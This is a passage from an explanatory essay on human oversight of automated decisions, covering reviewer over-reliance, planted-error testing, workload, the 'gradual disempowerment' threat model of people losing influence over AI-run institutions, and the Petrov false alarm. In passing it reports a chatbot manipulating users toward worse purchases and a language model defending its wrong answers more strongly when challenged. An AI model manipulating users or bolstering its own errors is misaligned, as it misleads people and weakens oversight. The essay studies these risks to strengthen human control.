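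Sele and Chugunova similarly found that participants were equally likely to change a prediction whether it came from the model or a person. When they did change one, they adjusted the person's prediction by about 0.9 percentiles more, even though the two predictions were nearly identical.

Hiding the fact that a recommendation came from software would be a poor way to use this finding. The experts still failed to correct all of the error when they thought a person had made it, and a reviewer who doesn't know she is checking software can't watch for the mistakes that software tends to make. The AI Act also expects overseers to understand the system they oversee. The finding is more useful for deciding what to check. If experts defer most to an AI when it is harsh, an auditor with limited time should probably start with the refusals and low marks, which also tend to do the most harm to the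 person concerned.

Warning labels don't seem much more effective. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic program could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as much as the fair one.

### Making reviewers think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to make reviewers think for themselves instead of giving them more to read. In its best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried three designs in an experiment with 199 participants. People either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. Compared with simply showing an explanation, these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

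Later results on judging before seeing the advice are mixed. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see the tool's assessment first and then confirm or modify it, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time. In the experiments, wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. But judging first did not help the doctors and medical students in the heart-sound study.

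The two findings can both be right. Judging first stops the AI's answer from influencing how a reviewer reads the file. But if she trusts the AI more than herself, she will still switch to its answer once she sees that it differs from hers. To keep her from dropping her first judgement unnoticed, an office could require her to give a reason when she switches, or send every disagreement to a colleague who hasn't seen either answer.

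*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested cognitive forcing in a different setting, where a chatbot tried to steer people into bad choices, such as a lower-rated hotel at a higher price. People without protection followed the chatbot's advice 71.7% of the time. A well-timed warning reduced this to 53.7% and was the only one of the four protections tested that made a significant difference. The same warning combined with cognitive forcing did not significantly reduce the rate, but the experiment doesn't show that forcing weakened the warning, because the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. None of the protections made people better at flagging manipulation.

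The bigger obstacle is staff time. If clerks must spend ten minutes judging each claim properly before they see the program's answer, an office with 400 claims a day would need more than eight clerks, and the program would save them hardly any time. An office that bought the program to save money will be tempted to ask for a quick first guess instead, which would defeat the purpose of judging first. It would do better to require a full first judgement on a random sample of claims. That would also keep the clerks in practice and give an auditor some decisions uninfluenced by the program to compare with the rest.

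### Planting errors

None of these remedies measures how many errors a deployer's own reviewers miss. Airports measure this for their baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. The software then shows the screener whether she caught or missed the fake threat, and her supervisors get a record of how many she caught.

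The method measures the screener's performance and gives her a reason to keep looking, since most screeners will never see a real bomb. It also gives her feedback, which participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment did not get and professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked.

An office could do the same by replacing some of its program's recommendations with wrong ones. Suppose it plants 60 errors among a clerk's cases over several weeks and she catches 30. Her catch rate is 30/60 = 50%, but 60 cases are only a sample, and she might have had a lucky or unlucky run. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

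50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 50% ± 13 points

Her true catch rate is therefore plausibly anywhere from about 37% to 63%. This is precise enough to show that she misses a lot of errors, but not to rank her against her colleagues. If another clerk catches 36 of 60, the 10-point difference could easily be due to chance. Halving the width of the interval, to about 44% to 56%, would take four times as many planted errors, or 240. The office can reach that precision faster by pooling the results of several clerks, which is usually enough to judge the arrangement they work in.

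At 72 seconds each, 60 extra cases take her only 72 minutes. Most of the work is in preparing believable errors and making sure none of them takes effect. If she approves a planted refusal, somebody has to stop the letter before it reaches a claimant. Anthropic avoided this problem in its experiment by changing only the text of the prompt.

Planted errors must resemble real ones because some kinds of mistake are much easier to see than others. Suppose a clerk catches 90% of obvious errors, such as a claimant aged 140, and 30% of subtle ones, such as a job that ended before the claim began. If a fifth of the program's real errors are obvious, her real catch rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. A test with equal numbers of both would put it at 60%, and one with only obvious errors at 90%. An office that wants its oversight to look good can therefore raise the measured rate by planting more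 obvious errors.

The best source of realistic cases to plant is probably the program's own past errors, found through audits and successful appeals, with the names and dates changed. These still leave out mistakes that nobody has noticed. Reviewers must also be unable to recognise a planted case by its format or timing.

The frequency of planted errors matters too. If 1% of the program's real recommendations are wrong and the office plants enough errors to raise the error rate to 5%, the clerk may check more carefully. The measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues, so an office that tests its staff for a month and then stops can't assume that they will stay as careful. But Bainbridge's worry that artificial failures would make operators distrust the computer also applies, since a clerk who expects planted errors may start to reject good recommendations.

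That is one reason to count false rejections. Another is that a clerk who rejects everything would catch all 60 planted errors. To count false rejections, the office needs a set of recommendations that someone has independently confirmed are right. If the clerk rejects 40 of 1,000 such recommendations, her false rejection rate is 4%. If the program is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 ordinary cases, she corrects 25 of the 50 wrong recommendations and wrongly rejects 38 of the 950 right ones. That leaves 63 errors, compared with 50 from the program alone.

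With a catch rate of 50%, she reduces errors only if she wrongly rejects fewer than 25 of the 950, or about 2.6%. If her true catch rate is 63%, at the top of the interval, the limit is about 3.3%. So this clerk probably adds errors, though the office might still want her if the errors she catches do much more harm than the ones she causes. The office could not have judged either point from the 50% catch rate alone.

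### Workload, refusal and independent evidence

When a test shows that reviewers are failing, the reason may have little to do with what is on their screens. Gaube and colleagues list time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions an organisation must provide. They warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it.

An organisation could use planted errors to set a sensible workload. The same clerks could work at two, five and ten minutes per claim for a few weeks each, in random order, while the organisation measures how many of the planted errors they catch. If they catch 20% at two minutes, 50% at five and 52% at ten, five minutes is a reasonable minimum. At that pace a clerk can review 96 claims in an eight-hour day. The office can then hire more clerks, or openly leave some claims to the program and audit a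 sample, instead of claiming that one person reviewed all 400.

The pressure to raise the workload will grow as the software improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research showing that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong and each takes five minutes to check, a reviewer who catches everything spends 100 minutes on each error she finds. If one in 200 is wrong, she spends almost 17 hours, so a bonus for each real error would have to be ten times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. According to the research, a rational company may respond by delaying its use of better AI, dropping the reviewer and accepting some failures, or even preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Another option would be to pay reviewers partly for how they handle planted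 cases, provided that false rejections count against them.

Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without being penalized. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The full report on the study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving users this guidance, ways to justify their overrides, and data on their own performance and biases.

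Performance data on reviewers can be used to punish them. A manager who sees that one clerk overrides the program twice as often as her colleagues may tell her to stop, although she might be the only one reading the files. It would be safer to judge reviewers only on cases where somebody has independently established the right answer, and never on how often they disagree with the program. Quotas should also allow for the time overrides take. Otherwise, a clerk who is allotted five minutes per claim and needs 20 to document a refusal falls four claims behind, and soon learns to refuse less often.

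A reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the system she is checking. Asking the system whether it is sure is a poor substitute. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check a language model's suggestions by questioning it. The more they challenged an answer, the more strongly the model's replies supported it, even when it was wrong. A reviewer who relies only on the model's output may become more confident in a mistake.

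Accurate information may not be enough if the system has already used it, as the students predicting maths scores found. The call screeners in Pittsburgh did better partly because they could open records that their tool had failed to load. For a benefits clerk, the equivalent might be the claimant's original letters, or permission to phone the employer and ask when the job ended. Phoning takes longer than reading a summary, so she will do it only if her quota leaves time.

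## Whether keeping people in their posts preserves human influence

A benefits clerk who catches few errors may still be worth employing if her post gives people some influence over the agency. A government could therefore require a person to sign benefits decisions, command police units or judge cases, even where software does the work better. On this view, improving individual decisions matters less than keeping people able to stop the agency if it begins to harm them.

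### Why states and firms serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose this hold. It starts from the observation that governments and markets serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs human police, who can refuse orders.

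This dependence is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it. The closest comparison is rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. They depend less on their taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them.

AI could make governments much less dependent on people. If AI did most of the work, taxes would come mainly from the profits of AI. If it ran surveillance and weapons, fewer people would be able to refuse an order. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Competition could bring this about without any machine seizing power, because a firm that kept strict human oversight would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept it would fear falling behind its rivals.

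Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution could make up for the loss of human influence in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would have money, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed them. They might eventually be unable to influence anything important, a loss that Kulveit and colleagues think could be permanent and even lead to human extinction.

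They list mandatory human oversight among the possible remedies but expect such limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more a company loses by keeping a person in charge, the more it gains by evading the rule.

The reasoning is stronger than the evidence. Oil states differ from other states in many ways besides their income, and no country has yet run without its people's work, so nobody can observe the effect directly.

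### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that they would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would also keep their formal power. With honest AI advisers, they should see any threat to that power coming and be able to agree on a response.

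The notes conclude that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI, which pursues aims that people don't share, or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. The author guesses that a world where AI is aligned and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either of these.

This is a good objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it offers little reassurance to people who own nothing. If anything, it strengthens the case for reserving posts in the police, the courts and the army for people. A ruler who needs only a few technicians to cooperate has much less to fear from refusals than one who needs thousands of officials.

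According to the notes, handing decisions to AI might not be bad, because a well-aligned system might govern better than people, who are often selfish and incompetent. Insisting on human decisions can do harm, and the students who made a model's maths predictions slightly worse are a small example. This is a good reason not to have people redo every decision, but a weaker reason to stop them from halting the system, since an official who rarely halts it spoils few decisions.

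Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People who lose work and status often organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, partly because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, so he thinks a uniform global loss of influence is unlikely.

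People probably would resist, but a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance has its best chance while employers still need workers. This is also a problem for another suggestion in the notes, that people can wait to respond until they understand the change better because it is gradual.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, answers briefly that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People will presumably keep these powers on paper, but a nominal overseer also has formal powers, without much real influence.

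### What an official can do without understanding the work

Suppose the clerk has approved a program's recommendations for ten years and can no longer assess a claim herself. She can't tell a sound refusal from a bad one, and she can't propose an alternative because she can't work out which rules apply or what the evidence supports. If the program slowly becomes harsher towards people with irregular work, she probably won't notice.

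But she may have other powers that need little expertise. She can delay signing a decision or refuse to sign it, and her refusal is a veto if the decision has no legal force without her signature. She can also tell a court or a journalist what the agency asked her to do. These powers are most useful against wrongs that an outsider would recognise. If a minister orders the agency to cut off everyone who attended a protest, she doesn't need to understand the program to know that she should refuse.

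Whether any of this works depends on other people. A week's delay helps if a court uses the week to hear the case, and testimony helps if somebody who hears it can act. Refusal helps only if the agency can't easily get another signature, but a nominal official's job takes no skill, so the agency can replace her the same afternoon with someone who will sign. When the agency needed a thousand clerks who could assess claims, it couldn't have dismissed them all without stopping the payments.

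People may also lose influence while they still have real work to do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. The teams could win even if their output reflected human values less well. A government that counted the people still in their posts would not detect this loss of influence.

### What Petrov knew and what he could do

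In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Under the protocol, he was supposed to rely on the computer, according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), for which he gave an interview.

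Petrov had reasons to doubt the alert. According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack. Radar operators told him they had detected nothing. He was also suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so clearly. He phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he was not certain and later put the odds that he was right at 50-50. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a missile launch, according to RFE/RL.

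The BBC calls his decision a breach of his instructions, but also says he had to decide whether the alert was real. He had no authority to launch missiles or to prevent a launch. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that alerts went up the chain of command automatically and that Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on their own soil. The BBC says retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Podvig's account is probably closer to the truth because it is much more specific about the procedure, though nobody knows how frightened leaders would have behaved that night.

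If Podvig is right, Petrov helped by giving his superiors a second opinion that contradicted the computer, not by refusing to press a button. His opinion was useful because he was an IT specialist who knew how the system checked its alerts, and he had evidence from other sensors. An official with only nominal oversight in his position would have had just the alert and an instruction to trust it.

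Petrov also believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, would have passed on the alarm. If so, a rule requiring an officer on duty would not have been enough. The case therefore supports keeping competent and fairly independent people in such posts, but gives little reason to keep people who merely sign off.

Petrov's case can't show how often even competent people help. It is famous because he turned out to be right. By his own estimate, he was just as likely to have been wrong, and if he had dismissed a real attack, people would now cite his case as an argument for automation.

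His superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him and moved him to another post. The reprimand was officially for mistakes in the logbook, but he said the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. Another duty officer who saw this might reasonably have concluded that it was safer to report whatever the computer showed.

### Keeping a power for later

A weak check may be worth keeping because people can strengthen it later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore it. If the law requires a human signature, an alarmed parliament can give the signer more time, more staff and better protection. This is harder once the law has been repealed, because parliament must first overcome opposition from companies that have built their business on its absence.

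But a veto is weak evidence that its holder is in charge, because a power can survive in law long after anyone could use it. British monarchs still formally approve every act of parliament, but none has refused since 1708, and one who refused today would probably lose the power altogether. Monarchs lost their influence largely through wars and revolts, though, so this is not an example of power slipping away unnoticed.

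A nominal post can also hide the loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. If a person signs every decision, a company can report that share as zero even when AI made almost all of them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armies might not detect small losses of human control until people have ceded their authority. Parliament won't strengthen a check it believes is working, and Green argues that human review can make a flawed system look acceptable.

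### Who will train the next reviewers?

A protected post still needs someone capable of filling it. People usually learn to judge hard cases by working through easy ones. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) gives basic contract review and simple code as examples of work that has little value in itself but teaches the judgement that senior jobs require. Companies can now give much of this work to AI.

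*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) cites early evidence from five studies, which suggest that junior workers have done worse, relative to others, in occupations more exposed to AI. The evidence doesn't yet cover these workers' next jobs, and some graduates may be training at smaller firms instead. In the experiment reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers expected AI to reduce hiring, especially at entry level. The complexity of the work affected how willing they were to use AI instead of hiring a junior, and the results suggest that simple, standardised tasks are most at risk. Managers may hire differently in practice, though.

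None of this shows that senior reviewers have become worse, since a decline would take years to appear. Suppose an office has 20 senior reviewers. One retires each year, and the office hires one junior a year, who takes ten years to train as a senior. If it stops hiring, the juniors already in training fill every vacancy for ten years, and nothing seems wrong. If it then starts hiring again, the first new senior is ready ten years later, after ten of the 20 have retired without a trained successor. If the law requires somebody in every post, the office will have to fill half of them with people who never learned the work.

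*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) calls this kind of loss "capability debt", because the savings come immediately and the harm comes later. The loss could begin before AI can do the work, since, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, firms and students have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect a machine to replace it. The Polish endoscopists had done thousands of colonoscopies before AI arrived, but juniors in this position would never get that practice.

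One possible response is to have people start by correcting AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* sketches a call-centre career that goes from handling calls to dealing with escalated cases, evaluating quality, designing the AI's conversations and finally supervising operations. It leaves open whether firms would pay for this. Juniors might also learn less from correcting an answer than from working one out, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people may be most needed when AI encounters something unusual or dangerous.

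*Dream machine* (2026), on the creative industries, reports that some other employers (Aardman, Larian, Games Workshop and Jagex) have committed to junior roles even where AI could do the work, because they think their future depends on it. A studio that wants skilled artists in ten years has a commercial reason to do this, but an agency that needs staff only for their signatures does not.

### What would make a reserved post a safeguard

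A reserved post protects people only if the official's refusal can block a decision. The system must be unable to act without her signature, and managers must be unable to pass the file to a colleague who is more willing to sign. The official would probably need a fixed term and protection from dismissal, and her refusals should go to a court or a public hearing.

The office also has to be able to work without the system for a while. If nobody can process claims by hand, a clerk who refuses to sign stops everyone's payments, and claimants and managers will press her to give in. Regularly processing claims by hand would prepare staff for such a stoppage, give juniors real cases to learn from and show whether the office could still run without the system.

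She would also need independent evidence and training, as any real reviewer would, to notice anything subtler than an outrageous order. The agency would have to keep paying for that training through long periods when she refused nothing.

Competition is harder for a single organisation to deal with. A company that reserves posts may lose customers to one that doesn't, and an army may fear being slower than its enemy. Courts and benefits offices face less of this pressure, because nobody can take a claim to a rival government. Reserved posts are therefore most likely to last in courts and public offices, where a refusal can also protect people from their own government.
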